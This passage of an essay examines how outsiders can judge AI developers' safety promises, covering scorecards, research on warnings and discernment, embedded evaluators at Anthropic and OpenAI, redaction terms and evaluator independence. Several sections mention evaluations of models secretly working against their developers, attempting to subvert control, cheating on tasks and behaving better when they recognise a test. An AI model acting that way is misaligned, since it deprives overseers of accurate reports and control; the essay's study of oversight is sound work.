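A wall of shame ranks B first, although A is much more careful. Counting precautions puts A first and B a distant second. Turning Zerner's colors into points, as in the middle row, also puts A first, but it ranks C above B because C gets points for making five promises, even though it kept none of them.

Counting only precautions also has a drawback, because C scores the same as a developer that took no precautions and made no promises. It seems better to publish two figures for each developer, the number of precautions it took and how many of its promises it kept. A would have 4 and "4 of 5", B would have 1 and "none made", and C would have 0 and "0 of 5". A developer then couldn't look good by making no promises, as B did, or by making promises it didn't keep, as C did.

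Any such scorecard needs evidence of what developers do. Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own publications, partly because this let each company control its own score. They recommend that a promise state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Companies could then report after six months what they had done about each promise, especially what they had changed because of it. They also want promises to suit the companies that make them, since scoring a company on guarding model weights makes little sense if it mostly doesn't develop models.

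Critics should judge plans separately from promises. According to AI Lab Watch, developers should sometimes explain what they would do in various situations, but should distinguish this from a binding commitment. If critics count every abandoned plan as a broken promise, developers will have a reason to stop publishing plans.

AI Lab Watch also recommends conditional commitments for measures that are expensive and only work if everybody takes them. The developer promises to act if it gets assurance that its competitors will too, and explains how it could get that assurance. Critics can't fault the developer for failing to act while its competitors refuse, but they can fault it for never explaining what assurance would be enough.

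### Warnings that lower belief in everything

Most people never look at a scorecard, but they do hear critics warn about AI companies. The closest evidence on the effects of such warnings comes from research on false news.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw fact-checks, others tips for spotting false news, and others media coverage of misinformation. All three made people less inclined to believe true items as well as false ones.

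Criticizing specific claims seems to help. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tagging particular headlines "Rated false" lowered belief in those headlines without reducing belief in the true ones.

General advice can still improve discernment if it lowers belief in false items more than belief in true ones. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment*, Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people tips for spotting false news. Americans who read the tips believed both mainstream and false headlines less, but their belief in false headlines fell more, so the gap in belief between the two grew by about a quarter.

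Suppose an audience believes 70 percent of kept promises and 50 percent of broken ones. A warning that "AI companies can't be trusted" might lower these figures to 55 and 35 percent. The audience becomes more cynical, but its discernment, the gap between the two figures, stays at 20 points. If critics instead identify particular broken promises, and belief in broken promises falls to 30 percent while belief in kept ones stays at 70, discernment doubles to 40 points.

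Neither approach makes people more likely to credit a developer for keeping a promise. Critics have to report kept promises too for that to happen, which is less exciting than reporting broken ones and may make them seem too close to the developer.

The comparison with news has limits. Most news people see is true, so losing belief in true items does a lot of harm, whereas developers have a much more mixed record on promises. A promise to pause may also go untested for years, while a headline is already true or false when somebody reads it.

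### METR inside Anthropic

Critics can report kept promises only if somebody has checked. Until recently, outside evaluators often got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't show whether the developer monitors all the models its staff use. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-level access.

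Anthropic announced an arrangement like this with METR on October 15. Six METR employees got company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

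METR began an assessment at Anthropic on August 12, before the announcement, and finished it on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data.

This work revealed information that readers could not have found in Anthropic's public documents. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the pace had not yet doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would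 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the wording mattered, because a developer automating its own research is approaching one of the dangers its framework is meant to detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

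The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, rather than only the much narrower categories it had announced in October, perhaps because the work began before then.

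Two weeks earlier, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which explains that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they had much less confidential evidence to reveal. As evaluators get deeper access, they will probably learn more that they can't publish, and readers will have to rely more on the evaluators' judgment.

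### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI has chosen narrower assignments. On November 16 it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

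| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI during training, testing and internal use (six people, four months) | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
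| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior (six weeks) | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can discount its conclusions accordingly.

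Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it found a serious problem in an unreleased OpenAI model, it would tell the committee but not the public. Transluce could appeal to the committee about OpenAI's restrictions, but OpenAI decides on access.

Limits on what evaluators can examine matter as much as redactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 50 percent chance that a developer kept a promise, and that the evaluators never report a breach by mistake. If they would find a real breach 60 percent of the time, a clean report should raise your estimate to 71 percent. If their access is so limited that they would find one only 10 percent of the time, a clean report should raise your estimate to 53 percent.

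Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge, although they plausibly do meet a separate commitment that OpenAI made to the White House. He is also glad that OpenAI voluntarily picked good evaluators and gave them worthwhile questions. His reaction is discerning because it gives OpenAI credit for what it did and would give it more for doing what Altman said.

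### Who pays the evaluators, and who can dismiss them?

A paid evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, mostly to analyze data. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But Anthropic is paying another embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, according to a report linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

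But an unpaid evaluator can still lose its access. Developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce employees who will work there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any powers it has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

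Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its November reports. METR then publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and criticized its wording, which a captured evaluator would have been less likely to do. But neither finding forced Anthropic to delay a model. We don't know how METR would behave, or whether it would keep its access, if a finding threatened to cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

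Critics can compare developers' promises with the terms they offer evaluators. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) later reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to Stan's summary, the companies were still asking for strict control on October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

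Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it still reviews and approves reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. That would be an improvement, because in June METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A right to approve reports may do less harm if the public knows a review is taking place and can draw its own conclusions from a missing report. It does more harm if evaluators soften their findings to get them approved, because readers can't detect this.

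### Tests that don't need permission

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by testing a model that anyone can use. The independent tracker that Whitehead reported on, for example, compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

Such tests need to cover each model separately. Suppose one of a developer's models cheats on 5 percent of its tasks and another on 60 percent. Anyone who trusted both equally would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

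A developer can't veto tests like these or redact the results. But the tests cover only models that outsiders can access, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. The tests also can't establish whether a developer kept a promise about its own conduct, such as running certain tests before release. A model may cheat a lot even if its developer kept every promise it made.

Government testers have more expertise than most outsiders, but they may still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. If testing is voluntary, a scorecard should record refusals as well as results.

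Critics could also compare developers more easily if several went through the same assessment instead of each negotiating its own terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. However, developers with more to hide can decline to take part.

### Giving auditors something to check

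Better access won't help much if developers' claims are too vague to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test just because its training taught it to pass that kind of test.

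Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building assessments around claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. Apollo is following this approach at OpenAI, where one of the four claims it will examine is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's control during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would refute this claim. If Apollo had seen most of the records and found no attempt, that would be good evidence for the claim, though not proof.

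Another of the four claims, "Training did not incentivize subversion", is harder to settle. Evaluators can look for rewards that encouraged bad behavior, but experts may disagree about what a particular reward taught the model. Cotra's objection still seems right for claims like this, and an auditor's conclusion will depend heavily on judgment.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. The assessments would cover how a developer monitors AI agents inside the company, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo lasts four months and its pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks, so neither is close to continuous. A developer that knows when its evaluators will leave can put off a decision until they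 have gone.

### Five questions about a new claim

A reader who hears a new promise can't inspect the developer but can ask questions in a sensible order. Suppose a developer announces, "Independent experts will test every new model before we release it."

1. Is it specific? The developer should say who counts as independent, what they will test for, and whether an update to an old model counts as new. If it won't, it can claim to have kept the promise whatever it does, and there is little point in asking anything else.

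2. Can anyone check it? The evaluators can confirm whether they received the model before its release, but not whether they received every model unless they know what the developer is building. If secrecy is necessary, the developer should name somebody outside the company who can see the evidence.

3. Who checked it, and on what terms? A reader should look for who chose and paid the evaluators, what they asked to see and didn't get, and who could change their report. The developer's own summary of an outside review is worth less than the review. If nobody has checked yet, the claim deserves roughly the credence that similar unchecked promises have earned.

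4. What would the developer lose by breaking it? A missed test might lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an employee's resignation. These have to be weighed against the gain from releasing the model on time, which may be far larger.

5. What is this developer's record on this kind of promise? A developer that has let outsiders test its last five models deserves more credence than one that has skipped two. Its record on watermarking images, or on political neutrality, is much less relevant. The developer's general reputation comes last because, in the White House study, the type of promise predicted the results better than the company did.
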